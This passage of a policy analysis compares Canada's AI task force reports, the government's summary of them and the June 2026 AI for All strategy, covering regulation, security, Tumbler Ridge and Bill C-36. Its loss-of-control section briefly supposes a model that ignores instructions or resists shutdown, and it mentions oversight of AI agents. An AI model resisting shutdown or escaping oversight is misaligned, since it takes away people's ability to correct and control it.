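Shelly Bruce, the former signals intelligence chief, had the most to say about security. Hemmadi reports that she wanted minimum security requirements for firms running large or widely used AI models. These firms would have to set up cyber defences, commission independent assessments and keep a record of every component in their systems. Developers would also have to report critical incidents and near-misses. The government could label a widely used technology a "system of importance", which would allow her old agency, the Communications Security Establishment, to offer advice and technical help to the firm running it.

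Bruce also wanted the government to add security to the mandate of CAISI, its AI safety institute, and wanted Canada to host the next major international meeting on AI safety and security. She recommended a new international secretariat too, but neither BetaKit nor Hemmadi explains what it would do.

Cari Covent, a former Canadian Tire executive, proposed a national system for tracking and investigating AI mishaps unrelated to security, such as crashes involving self-driving cars. This system and Bruce's reporting rule would together have given the government a fairly complete record of what was going wrong. Canada could have set this up without first deciding which uses of AI were too dangerous to allow.

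The other two members assigned to security concentrated on defence and industry. James Neufeld wanted the government to name a few AI companies as defence champions and help them export to NATO allies. Sam Ramadori warned that energy and data infrastructure were becoming military targets and said Canada needed a plan to protect them. He also proposed an investment fund for AI with both civilian and military uses.

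### The case for light rules

Daniel Debow, the chair of Build Canada, told the government not to revive AIDA and to "avoid new regulations", which he thought would stifle adoption. He recommended applying existing privacy and security laws instead. If the government had to regulate, he wanted the rules to be "clear and lightweight" and ready within six months.

Bergen, then head of the Council of Canadian Innovators, made a more developed argument. He thought it was too late for Canadian rules to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate applications that didn't exist yet. He also thought a long legislative process would leave companies unsure what the law would require. AIDA's two and a half years in Parliament support that last point, but his points about timing are weaker. A country can set conditions for products sold to its residents even if it had no part in developing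 them, as the EU does. His reasoning could also justify never regulating, because there will always be some models already built and others still to come.

Other members took a middle position and preferred incentives. Louis Têtu called for national standards, and Olivier Blais proposed a voluntary "Canadian AI trust label" for generative tools that are secure and explainable and leave people in control. Wells and Covent proposed using government contracts to reward companies that met ethics and safety criteria.

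Neither Debow nor Owen asked the government to bring back AIDA, and both wanted to move quickly with law that was already written. Debow thought the laws in force were enough, while Owen favoured already drafted bills that would create new duties and a regulator to enforce them.

Hemmadi summed up the split as industry groups against academics. That fairly describes the main camps, although Naylor, an academic, opposed new agencies, and Covent, a former executive, wanted a national system for investigating accidents. The mix of members therefore mattered. Three of the four people assigned to safe AI and public trust came from universities, and those three made most of the proposals for binding rules to protect users. If the government had added some of the human rights or civil liberties groups that complained of being left out, more of the reports would probably have argued for regulation.

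### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Discussion of losing control of advanced AI is much harder to find in the reports. Owen doesn't discuss it. He uses the term "systemic risk", which EU law applies to the most capable general-purpose models, but he means risks such as exposing users to harmful content. His footnotes cite the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI (the most advanced models), but he uses the paper only to support a general statement that governments must keep citizens safe.

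None of the recommendations in BetaKit's list, Hemmadi's three articles or ISED's Summary of Inputs is about loss of control. Some of the 32 reports could still discuss it in passages that nobody thought worth reporting, since BetaKit picked only three ideas from each member, 84 in total. But it is unlikely that any member made it a central recommendation, because journalists looking for interesting ideas would probably have noticed.

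In ISED's account of the reports, "control" always refers to Canadian control over technology, data centres or cloud services. Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser, used the word similarly in BetaKit's *An insider’s take on Canada’s AI task force report*. He said that if Canada didn't shore up its industries, its regulations wouldn't matter "because we won't have control".

Ramadori was the member most likely to raise AI safety, because LawZero exists to work on it. His best-known proposal was a "middle powers" coalition that would pool capital, research and computing capacity, and he saw France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom as strong candidates for membership. But he presented it as a democratic alternative to the dominance of the United States and China, and BetaKit and Hemmadi don't mention any safety conditions on the shared computers. The coalition could have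 been useful for safety, since governments with their own computing capacity can study advanced models without relying on the companies that make them, but it could also have added another competitor to the AI race.

Other people were already suggesting a coalition for AI safety. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy experts at a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa wanted middle powers, possibly led by Canada, to agree on limits for the technology. The meeting was about the second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio oversaw.

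Loss of control probably got so little attention for two reasons. First, ISED asked how to build trust, which standards would make AI products trustworthy, and what "emerging security risks" AI posed, but it didn't ask directly about loss of control. Second, officials may have thought Bengio's advisory group covered the subject, since it advises the government and CAISI on the risks of AI and how to address them, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. But the Summary of Inputs doesn't report any advice from the group.

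Some of the members' ideas would still have helped. Near-miss reports and independent assessments, which Bruce wanted for security, could also reveal that a model had ignored instructions or resisted being shut down. Wells's requirement for human oversight of AI agents addresses a small version of the same problem, and her red lines could cover systems that nobody understands well enough to control. These measures would need clear definitions to work this way, because a developer who thinks of an "incident" as a hack might not report a model that misbehaved on its own.

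### How ISED summarised the reports

ISED's Summary of Inputs covers the members' reports in about three pages and doesn't attribute any recommendation to a named member. On safety, it describes "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and "streamlined regulatory frameworks" with tiered risk assessments. That phrase combines an idea from Wells with wording Debow could have accepted. The summary mentions trust labels, dashboards and independent audits. It leaves out Owen's Digital Safety Commission, Adeyemi's bans, the rules that several members wanted for children and chatbots, and Debow's advice to avoid new regulations.

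Geist noticed this pattern by uploading all 32 reports to two chatbots, ChatGPT and Perplexity, and comparing their summaries with ISED's. He thought ISED had softened the members' advice on several subjects:

- **Regulation.** Some members wanted to act quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. ISED presented trust as a goal everyone shared.
- **Speed.** Members blamed slow procurement, funding and approvals for holding Canada back. Geist found no such admission in ISED's version.
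- **Money.** Some thought a lack of Canadian capital was the main reason companies couldn't grow, and some thought grants did harm by protecting weak firms from competition. Geist thought ISED avoided both arguments.

His method has an obvious weakness, because he checked one machine summary against others. He also asked the chatbots for areas of disagreement, whereas ISED says its models looked for "common themes". These different instructions could explain some of the difference between the results.

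The ChatGPT summary that Geist published, *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions*, is milder than his article. It describes a "striking level of consensus" on the diagnosis and "narrower but important divergences" on policy. It treats the dispute over regulation as being about whether binding rules should come before or after widespread use of AI. This fits some members' views but poorly describes those of Debow, who wanted no new rules if the government could avoid them. The summary also seems to understate some of the disagreement.

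People who read the reports support Geist's main point. BetaKit called the recommendations "a sometimes conflicting laundry list", and Hemmadi found members divided on whether Canada should make any new rules. Khan said the diagnosis was "often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not". He saw "genuinely different theories" behind the choices between picking winners and building a broad industry, and between moving fast and taking time to earn trust. BetaKit first reported that he had looked through some of the reports, but later wrote on its podcast page that he had read all 32.

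Geist's case is strongest on regulation and capital. Pichette wanted to require Canada's largest pension funds to put 5% of their assets into national technology priorities, a controversial idea that ISED's account of the reports omits. Geist slightly overstates his case on speed and procurement. ISED does mention "risk-averse purchasing behaviours", outdated computer systems and the need to cut administrative burdens. But it recommends better procurement alongside more grants, without saying that some members wanted better procurement instead of more grants.

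ISED warned that its conclusions were not "a granular view" of what people had said. Geist had doubted that the task force was broad enough or had enough time. After going through the results, he still wanted more perspectives, but he thought the members had taken the work seriously and given candid advice. He still doubted whether the government wanted to hear it.

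## What the June 2026 strategy took up and what it left out

The government published AI for All more than seven months after the sprint ended. By then Solomon had missed two deadlines, and a mass shooting had changed how Ottawa talked about AI safety.

### The delay

Solomon had promised the strategy by the end of 2025. On 3 December he told a House of Commons committee that it would come "in the new year", without explaining the delay (Global News, *Ottawa's 'refreshed' AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says*, 2025). In *Updated AI strategy to be Ottawa's focus in Q1, Solomon says*, Osman (2026) reported from a cabinet retreat in January that his next target was the first quarter of 2026. On the last day of that quarter, he blamed the delay on other issues and parliamentary business (Hemmadi, *New AI strategy is 'ready to go' but delayed by world events*, 2026).

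By 4 May Solomon had another explanation for the delay. He said the industry had "changed dramatically" since the consultations and that he was still consulting, according to *Delayed federal AI strategy coming soon, says minister* (Karadeglija, 2026). He mentioned recent meetings with labour leaders, environmentalists and young people. Critics had complained in the autumn that the task force had too little expertise on labour and none on the environment, so these meetings may have filled some of those gaps.

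Neither explanation supports limiting the consultation to 30 days. If the strategy was ready in March and only politics held it up, a longer consultation would have caused little delay. If Solomon still needed people's views in May, he had no strong reason to stop accepting public comments in October. He couldn't have known in October that he would miss his deadline, so the delay isn't evidence of bad faith. But the government then took 216 days to publish the strategy, about seven times as long as it had given the public to respond.

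### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, eight days after ISED published its Summary of Inputs, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school (DW, 2026). OpenAI later disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

Solomon summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, according to Global News (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to him on 26 February why the company had not referred the account to police. An automated system had flagged it for human reviewers, who found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that the company would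 have referred the first account under its newer rules, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police.

Ministers threatened legislation if OpenAI didn't change its practices, and they reconvened a Trudeau-era expert panel on online harms, according to headlines in The Logic. On 4 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to give the government a report on the company's new systems for identifying high-risk users. Solomon said he would ask CAISI to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

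This was very different from Solomon's first speech as minister, in which he warned against overemphasizing regulation. Teresa Scassa told Karadeglija in May that "the ground has shifted somewhat under the government's feet", citing public distrust of AI and concern about the part chatbots may have played in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The members had written their reports months earlier, so anything on chatbots in AI for All could be more a response to the shooting than to their advice.

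### What the government promised

AI for All is about 50 pages long and has six "pillars", which the government had already outlined in its spring economic update. Its spending totals $2.3 billion (Riehl, 2026, *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*), and some of its measures were not new (Global Government Forum, 2026, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*).

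The central argument of the text, the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, is that Canada will benefit from AI only if people use it, and that they will use it only if they trust it. The main targets are:

- nearly C$200 billion in added output, or 3% of GDP, with no date attached
- up to 250,000 new jobs from AI adoption by 2031
- up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031
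- an increase in business adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034
- a "world-leading" public supercomputer by 2031.

The adoption target could be easy or very hard to meet, depending on how the government defines adoption. Statistics Canada's 12% figure counts businesses that use AI to produce goods or services, but the government describes the 2034 goal as 60% of businesses having "adopted AI tools". Nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have already experimented with generative AI, so a loose definition would put 60% within reach. Under a strict definition, Canada would have to overtake the Nordic leaders, where the government puts adoption among such businesses at 29% to 42%.

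Much of the money is for companies, including C$700 million to help smaller firms pay for computing, C$500 million for regional adoption programmes and a C$500 million growth fund that can buy stakes in AI companies.

The first pillar, on safety, lists ten actions. In two of them, the government promised new laws: a consumer privacy law with "a fundamental right to privacy" and stronger protection for children's data, and online safety laws to deal with deepfakes, unsafe chatbots and other harms. It also wanted to stop companies from misusing personal data for surveillance pricing, or charging customers different prices based on what a company knows about them. Two other actions are to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation and to keep reviewing the law on the government's own use of personal data.

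The other six actions rely on research, standards and cooperation. CAISI will receive C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models. That is about 2% of the C$2.3 billion, roughly the share CAISI had in the 2024 budget's AI package. The government describes the money as expanding the institute but doesn't specify whether it is on top of the C$50 million from 2024. The government also plans a certification programme for trustworthy AI products, work on watermarking AI-generated content, renewed funding for AI standards, and more use of Canadian AI against fraud and cyberattacks. It will also "proactively work with frontier AI companies" on cyber and national security threats.

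None of the ten actions has a deadline, and only CAISI's specifies a funding amount. As written, none requires a developer to test a model before release or report a dangerous failure.

The strategy briefly addresses loss of control in a different pillar, on helping Canadian companies grow. A profile of LawZero describes its plan to build AI that can oversee the agents other labs are deploying, and the goal of keeping increasingly capable AI "aligned with human interests". The government promised to support research on Canadian models "built with safety at their core", but gave no amount. It also reported that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but treated this as a sign of low trust that holds back adoption and didn't discuss whether they might be right.

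### The members' advice compared with the strategy

The table compares ten of the members' recommendations with the text of AI for All, leaving aside the bills that came later. The first five recommendations are about safety.

| Recommendation | Result | Deciding passage in AI for All |
|---|---|---|
| Owen: an online safety law that covers AI platforms, with a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it | Partly adopted | Promises "online safety laws" and safe chatbots, but no regulator |
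| Owen: a privacy law with a right to human review of important automated decisions | Partly adopted | Promises a privacy law; mentions a "human-in-the-loop" only for government |
| Adeyemi and Wells: bans on the most dangerous uses | Absent | No bans on types of AI system; the nearest measure is the promise on surveillance pricing |
| Bruce: security requirements and incident reports for large AI developers | Absent | Offers to work with frontier companies; mentions incident reporting, but no action requires it |
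| Blais: a voluntary trust label | Adopted | "Canada Trusted AI Certification program" |
| Ramadori: a coalition of middle powers to pool capital, research and computing | Adopted | Expansion of the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany |
| Agrawal: five moonshots, one to cut waits for treatment to a tenth | Partly adopted | "AI Missions Program", starting with C$200 million for health; no target for waits |
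| Pichette: Cohere as national champion, with two contracts of over C$1 billion each | Partly adopted | Praises Cohere and makes government an "anchor customer"; no guaranteed contracts |
| Serbinis: C$9 billion in new investment funds | Partly adopted | C$500 million "Canadian Tech Growth Fund" |
| Pichette: large pension funds to put 5% of assets into national technology priorities | Absent | No such requirement; the finance department will study ways to encourage reinvestment |

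A different selection of proposals would give a different tally, and some of these verdicts are judgement calls, such as the one on Serbinis, who got only about an eighteenth of the money he asked for. Still, the government treated the safety and economic proposals in the table differently. On safety, it adopted the voluntary measure, left the laws for later and passed over the bans and the duties on developers. It funded more of the economic proposals, though with less money than members wanted.

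The strategy partly matched Debow's advice against new regulation. The government promised two new laws, but neither was a general AI law like AIDA.

### Did the members influence the strategy?

The government favoured many of these policies before it appointed the task force. Solomon's first speech as minister, the agreement with Cohere and the 2024 budget's funding for computing all came before the sprint. The 2025 budget then committed nearly C$1 billion over five years to public AI infrastructure. The C$700 million for smaller firms also expands an existing C$300 million fund. Members who recommended extending existing policies may have strengthened the case for doing so, but the government could have made the same choices without their advice.

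The official references to the task force are brief. In his foreword to AI for All, Solomon wrote that the government had "received insights from our 28-member expert AI Strategy Task Force" and that the strategy reflected the views of everyone consulted. The strategy doesn't mention the task force again or credit any measure to a member. The government's news release the next day credits "extensive consultations" without naming the task force.

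Ramadori's coalition is the proposal most likely to have influenced the strategy. AI for All calls for "a coalition of aligned democracies" that would pool research, talent, computing and purchasing power. Canada and Germany launched their alliance in February 2026, after he had submitted his report. But Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* points out that Canada was also strengthening its ties with other middle powers at the time, so the idea could have had other sources.

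Some members were close to the government in other ways. Osman mentions Pineau in connection with cabinet's discussion of the strategy in January, though Pineau is also a senior executive at Cohere. AI for All uses organisations linked to at least four members as examples: Cohere, LawZero, Pichette's Inovia and Têtu's Coveo. All four organisations are prominent enough that the government might have chosen them anyway.

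### Reactions

Many critics said the strategy lacked detail. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the lack of timelines "one of the biggest blind spots of this strategy" in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. He also couldn't tell who in government was responsible for meeting the goals. His criticism of the timelines applies more to safety than to the economy, because several of the main economic targets have a target year.

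In the same article, Sara Austin of Children First Canada said the government had "put the cart before the horse" by promoting adoption before safeguards were in place. Melissa Lantsman, the Conservative deputy leader, said the promised safety and security was "nowhere to be found in the documents". Avi Lewis, the NDP leader, called for strong regulation. NUPGE's *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), a statement from a federation of public sector unions, made a similar demand. In *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news*, Wong (2026) thought it unwise to embrace AI so fully before working out how to govern it.

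Brent Arnold, who chairs the Canadian Internet Society, objected to the whole approach, telling the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, "Instead of regulating AI, they're regulating digital spaces." That description also fits Owen's plan.

In *Evan Solomon*, Geist (2026) argued that weak privacy law would undermine the government's plans for sovereign computing. A provider with operations abroad may have to hand over Canadians' data under foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act, even if it stores the data in Canada. He wrote that sovereign infrastructure is "sovereignty theatre" without a privacy law strong enough to block such demands.

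Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, an industry group whose former head sat on the task force, also had reservations. He said the strategy spread its priorities too broadly and lacked a clear roadmap for helping Canadian AI companies grow.

Officials said the government had modelled a "high adoption scenario" to estimate how many jobs AI would create, according to CP24's *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (2026), but they gave no estimate of job losses. Signal49 Research, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, had projected an initial loss of 550,000 jobs by 2030 from AI and automation, a figure officials neither accepted nor disputed. ISED later told Global News that there was "currently little evidence of job losses in Canada due to AI adoption". Even if that is true, it is weak evidence of what would happen if adoption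 rose fivefold.

Solomon and Carney answered briefly. Solomon called AI for All a "pro-worker job strategy", conceded that AI could be "disruptive" and pointed to the money for training. Global News reported on launch day that Carney had promised new "legislation, regulations and standards to protect your data, your privacy, your children". Neither gave a date for the privacy or online safety bills, but the government began introducing legislation within two weeks.

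### The bills that followed

On 15 June 2026 Solomon tabled Bill C-36, which would replace Canada's 25-year-old private-sector privacy law. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Bennett Jones, describes it as continuing the implementation of AI for All. The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*, 2026).

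Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) adds that the bill includes rights against automated decision-making. It gives the maximum fine as C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, but Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) gives C$10 million or 3%. The figures are probably for different penalty tiers.

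*Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that, in the same month, the government introduced a bill that would require social media platforms to ban children under 16. When AI for All came out, the government was still reviewing whether to restrict chatbots for the same age group. Wells had wanted to go further and keep everyone under 18 away from AI companions.

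The bills most closely resemble Owen's advice. The government plans a regulator with the name he used, the Digital Safety Commission, to oversee both online safety and privacy. But he drew on the old online harms bill, which officials could have used without reading his report.

Experts disagreed about the regulator, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* welcomes the new privacy rights but objects that cabinet would appoint the commission and that it would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for promoting the AI industry. Canada's independent Privacy Commissioner would lose authority over the private sector. If the commission reports to Solomon, it may struggle to win the public trust that Owen wanted it to build.

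The new rules are also not expected soon. Solomon said he wanted to be "super careful" with surveillance pricing, and those rules are unlikely to take effect before 2028, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026). Parliament Audit says the privacy law will probably take effect around 2030. On 19 September 2026, almost a year after Solomon named the task force, Rijo reported that Bill C-36 was still waiting for Parliament's autumn sitting.
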